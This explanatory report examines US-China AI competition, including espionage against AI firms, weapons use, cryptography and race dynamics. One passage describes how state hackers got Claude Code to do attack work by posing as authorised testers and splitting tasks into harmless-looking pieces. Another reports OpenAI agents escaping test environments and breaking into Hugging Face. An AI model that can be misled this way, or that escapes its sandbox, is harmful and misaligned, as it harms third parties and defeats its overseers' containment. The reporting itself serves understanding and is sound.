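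Proofpoint found a campaign in July 2026 that targeted people who advise on AI policy. *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) describes how the hackers posed first as Lynne Edwards Parker, a former White House science official, and then as a well-known foreign policy expert. They invited their targets to join an invented "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or contribute to an invented Senate report on AI export controls. People who replied got a link to a fake login page. According to *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the hackers also posed as an Anthropic employee and aimed to get into the targets' cloud accounts.

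The targets listed in Greig's article worked at universities, think tanks and law firms, not AI companies, despite the article's headline. Their emails would be more useful for learning Washington's plans for export controls than for building a model. Those plans would interest a government most, although Chinese chip buyers would also want to know them. The same group had earlier targeted defence contractors and think tanks in the United States and Japan, which also suggests a state customer. State direction is probable but not shown, because Proofpoint's term for the group, "China-aligned", describes only whose interests it serves. Greig's article does not report any compromised accounts.

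CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, said in June 2026 that groups affiliated with China had been the biggest espionage threat to the technology industry over the past year, according to *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. CrowdStrike sees many intrusions through its customers, so its ranking deserves some weight. However, the ranking covers the whole industry and doesn't show how often these groups got into an AI developer's systems.

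The spying claims about Alice Huang and Nvidia would be a much bigger case, but the officials behind them have not published their evidence.

### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to his personal account. They described Google's AI chips, the systems that link thousands of chips, and the software that manages them. During that time a Chinese start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer. He then founded his own company in China and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by adapting Google's technology.

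Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. Each theft count carries up to 10 years in prison, and each espionage count up to 15. Ding's lawyers argued that the files were not secret, because thousands of Google employees could open them. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14 counts.

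Ding was convicted of economic espionage, which under American law means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or an organisation it controls. Prosecutors did not have to show that the Chinese government asked for the theft or knew of it, so the verdict does not prove that Beijing was behind it. Instead, they relied on Ding's plans to work with two state-controlled organisations and on his application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai, in which he said he wanted to help China reach international standards in computing infrastructure.

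Private gain and company benefit are therefore well established. The jury also found that Ding meant to help the Chinese state, but his intentions are not evidence of what officials knew. The programme does show how the state can encourage theft without ordering it. If officials reward engineers for bringing advanced knowledge home without asking where it came from, some will bring their employers' files.

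### Attacks made with AI

Hackers can also use an American company's AI model to attack others. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers told Claude that they were a security firm doing authorised tests and split the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude then searched for valuable databases, wrote attack code and sorted the stolen data (Smith, 2025, *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case’*).

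Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people still chose the targets and approved the main steps. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded. Claude also made mistakes, inventing passwords and presenting public information as secret.

Critics doubted the report. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that other companies need to recognise the same attackers. Some did not believe that hackers could get so much useful work out of a model that often failed ordinary users. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people to get open models regulated.

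The doubts about automation now look much weaker. In July 2026 an attacker used up to eight AI agents at once against Taiwan's government. Lee reports that in four days the agents mapped 21 systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security firm Dream, which described the attack, could not tell which model the attacker had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion but did not say who was responsible.

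Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that the Chinese state had sponsored the 2025 campaign, but gave outsiders no way to check. China's foreign ministry said the company had made accusations without evidence and that China opposes hacking, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* (2025). Anthropic campaigns for tougher policies on China, so it benefits from such findings. But it was also admitting that hackers had fooled its own product, and it could see the requests and accounts they used. The choice of targets fits a spy agency. State direction is plausible, but the public has to rely on Anthropic's account.

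### The breaches of US agencies

On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that US officials thought hackers tied to China were most likely behind several recent breaches of government networks. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the targets included a system used by the CIA and other intelligence agencies. The hackers also appear to have hit the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police use to look up wanted people and stolen property.

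The damage is unclear. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* has a headline about "classified" systems, but Bureau of AI's *China-linked hackers suspected of ARTEX AI-assisted breaches of CIA platform* (2026), an entry in an online list of AI incidents, describes the CIA's system as an unclassified platform for analysing public information. Access to even an unclassified platform could reveal to a foreign spy agency what American analysts are interested in.

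The hackers used Artex, a program that lets AI agents carry out the stages of an attack with little human help. It has no model of its own and works with other developers' models. A Chinese security engineer, Li Puhua, published it in August 2026 as a tool for defenders. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that he withdrew it in October after hackers had misused it, and that he denied responsibility for their crimes. Copies still circulate, and some attacks have gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

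Anyone could download Artex, so its Chinese origin is very weak evidence of who attacked the agencies. A "variety" of hackers have used it since August, according to an FBI alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). In one campaign, hackers seeking money attacked South Korean financial institutions and took the personal details of about 67,000 people. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet. Microsoft has identified Chinese state-aligned groups among the tool's many users.

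Officials must therefore have other reasons for suspecting China. They told the Times that they had grown more confident since November, but did not publish their reasons. SpyCloud, a Texas security firm, gave the newspaper research based on a server that the hackers appeared to have rented. Such evidence could link several attacks to one team. The Chinese embassy rejected the allegations, according to Bureau of AI. Reuters could not verify the Times report.

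The targets suggest spying more than crime, at least in the CIA's case. But "tied to China" could mean a ministry, a contractor or a freelancer. The public evidence makes a Chinese connection likely, while state direction is still an allegation.

### China's accusations and an American admission

DeepSeek limited new registrations on 27 January 2025 because of what it called large-scale malicious attacks. XLab, a research unit of the Chinese security company QAX, found that attackers had been flooding DeepSeek with traffic since early January. Chinese state media stressed that many of the attacking IP addresses were American. However, the traffic in such attacks comes from hijacked or rented machines, so the addresses do not show who controls them.

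XLab traced one wave of attack traffic against DeepSeek to two botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices. In August 2025 American prosecutors charged a 22-year-old man from Oregon with running one of them, RapperBot, and renting it out for profit. Nobody has publicly identified the customer who chose DeepSeek as a target, and there is no evidence that the US government was involved. Flooding a service with traffic does not involve stealing anything from it, so this was closer to vandalism than to spying.

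China's accusations against the NSA are more serious. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security said the NSA had attacked the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. It said the agency had first stolen data from employees' phones in 2022 and later used 42 hacking tools against the centre's network. Banks, power grids and satellite navigation depend on accurate time. According to Feng, Lin Jian described the operation as preparation for sabotage and said the United States had never responded to the charge.

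Chinese investigators said that one of the tools closely resembled DanderSpritz, an NSA program. The resemblance is relevant, but DanderSpritz leaked onto the internet in 2017, so, as with Artex, others could have used it. A military power might want to reach the target. As with many American accusations, the claim of state direction comes from an intelligence agency that has kept secret any stronger evidence it may have. The NSA's silence proves nothing, because it rarely comments on its operations.

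The evidence is far better for an older case, the NSA's hacking of Huawei. In 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel published NSA documents, leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, about an operation called Shotgiant. The NSA had entered servers at Huawei's headquarters and copied emails and product source code. It wanted to learn about Huawei's links to the Chinese military and to be able to spy through Huawei equipment in other countries. Because these are the agency's own records, they establish state direction more firmly than anything published about Chinese hacking of an American AI company.

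American officials used to avoid discussing such operations. On 8 September 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the United States was spying on China more broadly, including on companies, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). He named AI, semiconductors and biotechnology. China Military's *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026), a reprinted Global Times opinion piece, notes that the New York Times called the remarks "rare". CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) reports only that Ellis "implied" that American agencies were spying on Beijing. He is not reported to have named a company or an operation, but he was describing his own agency's policy, so his remarks amount to an admission of state direction.

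China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards because Washington has long condemned other countries for stealing commercial secrets. The ministry threatened to punish spying under China's Counter-Espionage Law. China Daily's *China firmly against US espionage activities* (2026) also reports the ministry's argument that Chinese advances came from researchers' work and do not justify intelligence operations.

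The United States has traditionally said that it spies for its own security and does not give stolen secrets to its companies. In 2015 President Barack Obama and Xi each promised that their government would not support hacking for companies' commercial benefit. No public evidence shows that the CIA or NSA has passed Chinese AI secrets to OpenAI or Nvidia. But the distinction is hard to maintain when both governments call AI leadership a matter of national security. Intelligence on Huawei's chip yields, for example, would help officials set export controls, which affect what Nvidia and its rivals can sell.

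### Why model weights matter

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights gets the full result of its training run, which distillation cannot provide. The thief could also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer could not monitor how people use the stolen copy or block their access to it.

Export controls offer little protection here, because running one copy of a model takes very few chips. The leading American developers do not publish the size of their models, but Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, gives a rough idea. At one byte per parameter, it would take up 2.8 terabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 20 of them could just hold the weights, and three eight-chip servers would leave some memory for running the model. That could be enough for a team of government hackers, though not for a company competing with OpenAI for customers.

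A stolen model would go out of date as its developer released better ones. If China is about seven months behind, stealing one model would save it roughly that much time. The value of the theft would depend on what the model could do in those months. On 2 December 2026 the NSA called unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate one, according to AsiaOne. A government that stole the models behind such discoveries might be able to reproduce them before others had replaced their encryption.

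### How well do OpenAI and Anthropic protect them?

The usual yardstick is a five-level scale that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published in 2024. Each level describes the attackers that a developer's defences should be able to stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs | a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | a skilled professional | a few weeks, up to $10,000 |
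| 3 | crime syndicates and ordinary insiders | ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | the top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below security level 3. According to The Jerusalem Post, the report cited two people familiar with the matter. A company at that level can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop a government's best hackers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). A state that made stealing from such a company a top priority could spend a thousand times as much as the attackers that level 3 is meant to stop.

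Anthropic told Reuters that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems, and that the company keeps some of its security measures secret. The rating could therefore be too low if RAND missed defences, or too high if it missed weaknesses. OpenAI did not immediately comment.

The main conclusion does not depend on the rating, at least for Anthropic. The company acknowledged in its own August risk report that its security was insufficient against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques or against sophisticated insiders, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026).

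Better protection would slow the companies down. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they would need to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access. These measures would inconvenience researchers who train and test models every day. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies should "be required to do a lot more". A rule that applied to all of them would remove the fear of losing ground to a less careful American rival, but they could still worry about losing ground to Chinese companies.

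One cheaper defence is to limit outgoing traffic, since the weights are so large. Stealing 2.8 terabytes from a data centre would take about six hours at one gigabit per second. At ten megabits per second it would take 26 days, giving the developer's security staff much longer to notice.

### Has anyone stolen frontier weights?

The best-known loss of model weights was a leak in March 2023, when someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. Llama was not the most capable model of its time, and no evidence links the leak to a government.

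No company or government has publicly reported that China or anyone else has stolen a frontier model's weights. Representative Ro Khanna warned in October 2026 about what Chinese theft of advanced models could do to the American lead. The test results of Chinese models offer some indirect reassurance, because a company that released a stolen American model would probably not be months behind American companies.

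The lack of a known case is decent evidence that Chinese companies are not building their products on stolen weights. It is much weaker evidence about what intelligence agencies have, because a spy agency would have no reason to release what it stole, and a victim might not notice the theft or might keep quiet about it.

Methods are easier to steal than weights, and RAND's security levels do not measure how well a company protects its methods. A description of a new training technique can fit into an email, so a limit on outgoing traffic would not stop someone from sending it. An employee can also remember the technique and take it to his next job. Ding copied files about chips and data centres out of Google's network months before the company found out.

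## What military and intelligence uses are at stake?

Both countries' armed forces are adopting commercial AI. American forces used AI to help select targets in the Iran war of 2026. The Pentagon has not published its investigation of a strike that killed more than 100 children at a school there. On the Chinese side, journalists have found papers, tenders and prototypes that mention DeepSeek, and Anthropic has described a researcher with links to the Chinese military who used Claude to write software for planning attacks. This evidence shows that the Chinese military is pursuing AI, but not what its forces could do with it in a war. A lead of a few months in AI models probably matters most in hacking and code-breaking.

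### Why the US treats AI chips as military goods

BIS has justified its chip controls since 2022 mainly by the danger that China will use AI for weapons and surveillance. But armed forces need few chips to run a finished model. Reuters found in January 2024 that Chinese military bodies and state research institutes had bought restricted Nvidia chips in small batches, and no export rule is likely to stop purchases that small. The military argument for controls therefore depends on restricting civilian companies' access to chips, because those companies need huge numbers of them to train models that the armed forces can then use.

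American officials say that Chinese policy encourages this. Under military-civil fusion, which Xi made a national strategy in 2015, the government tries to remove the barriers between civilian and military industry so that each can use the other's technology. A 2017 law also requires Chinese organisations to support intelligence work. In a 2025 study, Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. About three quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts declared no state ownership. So the PLA buys AI from ordinary companies, although the study does not show that every Chinese AI company works for it.

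The Pentagon also relies on commercial AI companies, eight of which have agreed to run their systems on its classified networks. American companies can refuse the Pentagon's demands, but doing so may harm them. Anthropic would not drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action, according to Defense One (2026). No Chinese AI company is publicly known to have fought the PLA in this way, either because the companies comply or because their disputes stay private.

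### DeepSeek in Chinese military documents

In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The official said the company appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers. Reuters could not verify the figure.

That October, Reuters published its own review of hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records. It had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a self-driving military support vehicle that used DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. These figures do not show whether the assessments were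 any good.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | someone tried an idea | whether it works outside the laboratory |
| Tender | a military unit wants to buy something | whether anyone supplied it |
| Contract award | a supplier agreed to deliver | whether the product works and soldiers use it |
| Prototype | it worked at least once, in conditions its maker chose | whether it works in large numbers against an enemy |
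| Use in war | forces rely on it | whether it helped them to win |

Most of the public evidence about DeepSeek and the PLA belongs in the first four rows. This is partly because China has not fought a major war since 1979, so even a very capable system could not have reached the last row.

The documents also contain little information about DeepSeek's own role. A military unit can download its open-weight models without the company's help or knowledge, and although V3's original licence forbids military use, R1's allows almost any use. Militaries can use American open-weight models in the same way. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, had adapted Meta's Llama for military intelligence work, which Meta's terms prohibit. The State Department official went further and alleged that DeepSeek had helped "willingly". Contracts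 or messages could prove that, but the official published none.

### Chinese military researchers and Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes three Chinese cases of weapons-related work. In the most serious one, a researcher used Claude to write software for planning electronic warfare and attacks on air defences. The researcher produced 12 versions and, midway through, changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic says account data linked this person to Chinese research institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences.

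In another case, a user worked on a proposal of more than 200 pages for a naval defence system. Anthropic thinks the user was associated with a Chinese arms manufacturer but could not identify which one. In the third case, someone who claimed to lead a team of three defence intelligence writers used Claude to collect public information about foreign weapons and draft briefings for Chinese leaders.

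These cases are better evidence of intent than a tender, because Anthropic could see the work itself, but they are still weak evidence of capability. The planning software ran on simulated scenarios, and nobody outside China knows whether a military unit adopted it. Anthropic's report covers six weapons-related cases. Users test-fired a weapon in only one, in Yemen, and the test appears to have failed.

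The same report contains stronger evidence that AI is being used for surveillance. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), a Chinese intelligence office that monitors religious affairs replaced many teams of analysts with a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Chinese officials also used Claude to judge how politically sensitive social media posts were and to select people for "control". Surveillance of this kind needs only data, software and staff, so an office can start using a model much faster than an army can.

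### Maven in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System, built by the American software company Palantir, is the Pentagon's main AI system for finding and choosing targets. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen. It then classifies possible targets and recommends weapons, according to Air Force Times. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets in Iran and help choose the weapons.

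The war began on 28 February 2026. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The Pentagon also used commercial AI other than Maven. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026), an article hostile to the administration, reports that the government said in a federal lawsuit that AI from Elon Musk's company had helped to enable strikes.

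This is far better evidence of military use than anything public about China, because it comes from the government and from a war. It shows that AI helped American forces strike quickly, but not that the speed helped them win. Nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces and tankers. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

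### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, a missile hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. It killed more than 100 children, according to AP (2026). Iranian state media say 168 children and 14 teachers died.

In March, a preliminary US military investigation found that American forces were responsible for the strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Officers had drawn up the target coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data that still listed the school as part of a neighbouring military base, according to Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school*. In July, three sources told CNN that officers, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck the intelligence. The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's software for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence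 warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

People disagree about whether AI was also to blame. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators looked into the question, and that Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Samaa TV reports that officials familiar with the investigation thought human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

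No public evidence shows that an AI model picked the school, and the outdated record is enough to explain the mistake. But AI could have contributed without choosing the target. Software that ranks targets from a database passes on the database's errors, and forces that strike a target every minute and a half have little time to catch them. If CNN's sources are right, the software flagged the problem and people overrode it, a human error that becomes more likely as the pace of strikes increases.

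The Pentagon could settle much of this, but it has published almost nothing. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Central Command, which ran the campaign, cited the investigation and declined to say whether AI played a role, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Investigators reportedly submitted their findings in April, but Congress had not received them by July, according to Egypt Independent (2026), and the Pentagon still had not released them by late November. US officials have been much more open about how AI sped up the campaign than about whether it contributed to the campaign's worst known mistake.

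Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the reported findings show a violation of the laws of war, whatever the cause. That judgement does not depend on whether AI was used, since the laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target.

### How each government sees the other's models

In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Writing in the journal of China's internet regulator, he warned that some countries could now find software flaws quickly and in large numbers, putting China's critical infrastructure at risk. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that he also did not mention China's own hacking. His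 list of six AI risks began with threats to political security, such as cheap, mass-produced rumours, and placed hacking further down.

Chen had reason to worry even without an attack. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (April 2026) had reported that the NSA, which spies on foreign communications, was using Mythos Preview. The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was then arguing that Anthropic's products were a security risk.

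Washington most fears that China will get hold of American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave that reason in June when he barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* cites a report in The Economist that Mythos 5 had broken into NSA systems during controlled tests. Both governments are reacting mainly to what the models can do, and neither can see how the other's intelligence services are using them.

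### The dispute over cryptography research

Code-breaking has made this fear more specific. Much of the encryption that protects banking and private messages depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers in an instant, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a practical time. A government that found such a method could read other countries' messages, including old ones it had copied and stored. According to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade* (Sabin, 2026), the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

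In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the US government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to encryption. He writes that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause this work, he reports, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) cites an earlier New York Times report that the NSA also wanted any further research limited to a small team that worked closely with the agency.

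Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that both had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography (Anthropic, 2026). The statement did not name the affected systems or announce a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. The weaknesses do not affect newer "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers and relies on different mathematics. On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had requested a pause and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026). Those reports rely on unnamed people, so the request remains unconfirmed. The NSA may also have asked for a pause in this one area without regarding that as slowing AI.

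A pause would reduce the amount of dangerous knowledge that a spy could steal from Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which can reliably keep out a government's best hackers. But the weaknesses are in the mathematics of the encryption, so researchers in China could find them independently. Both companies make this argument, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser. If Chinese models are about seven months behind, a pause would gain months at most unless organisations used the time to replace their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027.

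### Is it enough to have the best model?

Many military analysts think that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that the countries that gain most from a new military technology are the ones that can pay for it and reorganise their forces around it, whether or not they invented it. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, for example, but the United States and Japan used it most effectively in the Second World War.

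A simple calculation shows why this could apply to AI. Suppose one army has the newest models but takes 24 months to put one into service, while its rival's models are seven months behind but enter service in 12 months. The first army then fights with models 24 months behind the frontier, and its rival with models 19 months behind. Long delays are realistic, since the Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, almost nine years before the Iran war. In Iran, good models and years of practice were still not enough. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) argues that strategic air power failed again there even with AI's help.

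A hacking team can switch to a new model in a day, without building equipment or retraining an army. Being first also matters more in hacking, because a flaw loses much of its value once someone has fixed it. The NSA was using Mythos Preview the same month Anthropic began sharing it with selected users. In the government hacking tests, the best American models often took full control of the target, while Kimi K3 never did. Martin also describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two university students, that used Claude to find several unknown flaws in a major security product. In that case, access to a strong model seems to have mattered more than having a large organisation.

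Even in hacking, a better model does not necessarily lead to more attacks. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, warned that frontier models could change hacking within months. According to Martin, reports of software flaws had reached record levels by September, but attacks had not risen in proportion. The military case for protecting a lead of a few months is therefore strongest for hacking and code-breaking, and much weaker for the weapons that BIS put first when it introduced the controls.

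## Does the competition make AI more dangerous, and can it be limited?

Competition gives both countries a reason to spend less time making AI safe. It has already weakened one American rule. In May 2026, Trump dropped a planned order on government review of new models after technology executives argued that it would slow American companies in their competition with China. It is hard to say how much danger this adds, partly because there is little evidence that Beijing is competing in the way Washington describes. By early December, the two governments had agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. They had not announced any limit on how fast or how far companies may develop AI.

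### Is there a race?

Chinese and American companies compete for customers, but safety researchers worry about a different race, to reach full recursive self-improvement, which might make a lead of a few months permanent. Anthropic argues in a paper about AI leadership in 2028 that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI. If Chinese officials reason the same way, they must also want to win this race.

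Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University disputes this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argues that there is little evidence that the Chinese state is pushing for superhuman AI or for dominance through it, and that Chinese policy is mostly about putting AI to use. China's plans since then largely support his view. The AI+ programme sets targets for adoption, and the new five-year plan has one ambiguous phrase about general AI. His case is weaker for Chinese companies, since DeepSeek's founder says he hopes to build AGI. A speaker on the podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are* says China is running several races at once, including one to keep pace with American models.

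Ó hÉigeartaigh also thinks that describing the competition as a race can cause one. In this account, Washington restricts China's access to chips because it believes China is racing. Beijing then spends more on its own chips and treats AI as a matter of national security, which Washington cites as proof that it was right. Part of this has happened, but China was already pursuing its own chips and AI leadership years before the American controls, having set up its first chip fund in 2014 and its plan for AI leadership in 2017.

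Even people who accept that there is a contest disagree about what a country would gain by winning it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities a country would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a small advantage in models would become military domination. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes much of the present struggle to the idea that the first country to reach AGI wins everything, and finds that competition has delayed an international framework for AI safety.

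China's published plans are decent evidence that its government is not racing for superhuman AI now, but little evidence of what it would do after seeing an American model build its own successor. A government can change its policy faster than it can build data centres, so American planners have some reason to prepare for a race that has not started, although preparing makes one more likely.

### A model of a race

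Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out how racing could lead to disaster in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down:

progress = capability − safety level

The team with the most progress wins, and only its safety level matters for the outcome:

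chance of disaster = 1 − winner's safety level

A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it does not mind which team wins safely, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, its progress is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. B can beat that with a safety level just under 0.3, which gives it nearly a 30% chance of a safe win, worth 1 to B. If B lets A win, A has a 50% chance of a safe win, worth 0.5 to B, so B's expected payoff is only 0.25. B therefore cuts its safety and overtakes A.

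If A chooses 0.4 instead, B would have to go below 0.2 to win. That is worth slightly less than 0.2, while letting A win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. B has nothing to gain by overtaking. So 0.4 is the highest safety level A can afford, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The general rule for two teams is

leader's highest affordable safety level = lead in capability ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. More rivalry raises the risk. With the same lead of 0.2, an enmity of 0.25 allows a safety level of 0.8 and a 20% chance of disaster, while an enmity of 1 allows only 0.2 and gives an 80% chance.

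Surprisingly, teams can have more reason to cut safety when they know each other's capability. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety a little improves its chances only a little. If the teams can see that they are close, a small cut is enough to decide the race. The table assumes that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the leader picks the highest safety level that keeps it ahead.

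| Enmity | Average chance of disaster, nobody's capability known | Average chance of disaster, both capabilities known |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% |

Knowledge can also increase safety. At an enmity of 1, a leader that knows its lead exceeds 0.5 chooses more safety than it would without knowing, but a lead that large occurs in only a quarter of cases.

Adding teams also usually raises the risk of disaster. With five teams that know nothing and an enmity of 0.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%, up from zero with two teams.

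### How well does it fit the United States and China?

The percentages apply only within the model, because nobody can measure safety or enmity on these scales. The assumptions are more useful, since each can be checked against the facts.

Each team in the model is a single actor, but the closest race in AI is among American companies. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that these companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the nearest rival determines how much safety work a leader can do without losing its lead, a rule binding all American companies would help even if China did nothing, because OpenAI's nearest rival is usually Anthropic or Google.

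Safety does not always slow development. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, the public library of models. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have since delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A more careful company might have lost less time.

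The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were test systems, and no one had won the race. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Bauschard doubt another of its assumptions, that the race ends in one decisive victory. If AI's effects arrive gradually, competitors lose much less by coming second and have less reason to cut safety.

The fit is uncomfortably good on information. Companies publish test results within hours of a release, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights, and each government spies on the other country's companies, so both sides know that the race is close.

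Unlike the teams in the model, the United States and China can make a deal, though each would have to be able to check that the other was keeping it.

### Threatening to sabotage each other

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way to make AI competition safer without a deal between the rival states. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang has since become Meta's AI chief. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and because every state would know this in advance, none would try.

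An attacking state would begin by spying on the project. It could then sabotage it covertly, for example through an employee who corrupts a training run, and go on to open cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling. Bombing the data centre would come last. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in this position because AI projects are so exposed to attack. To keep the situation stable, they recommend making the steps of escalation clear to everyone, building data centres far from cities and considering inspections.

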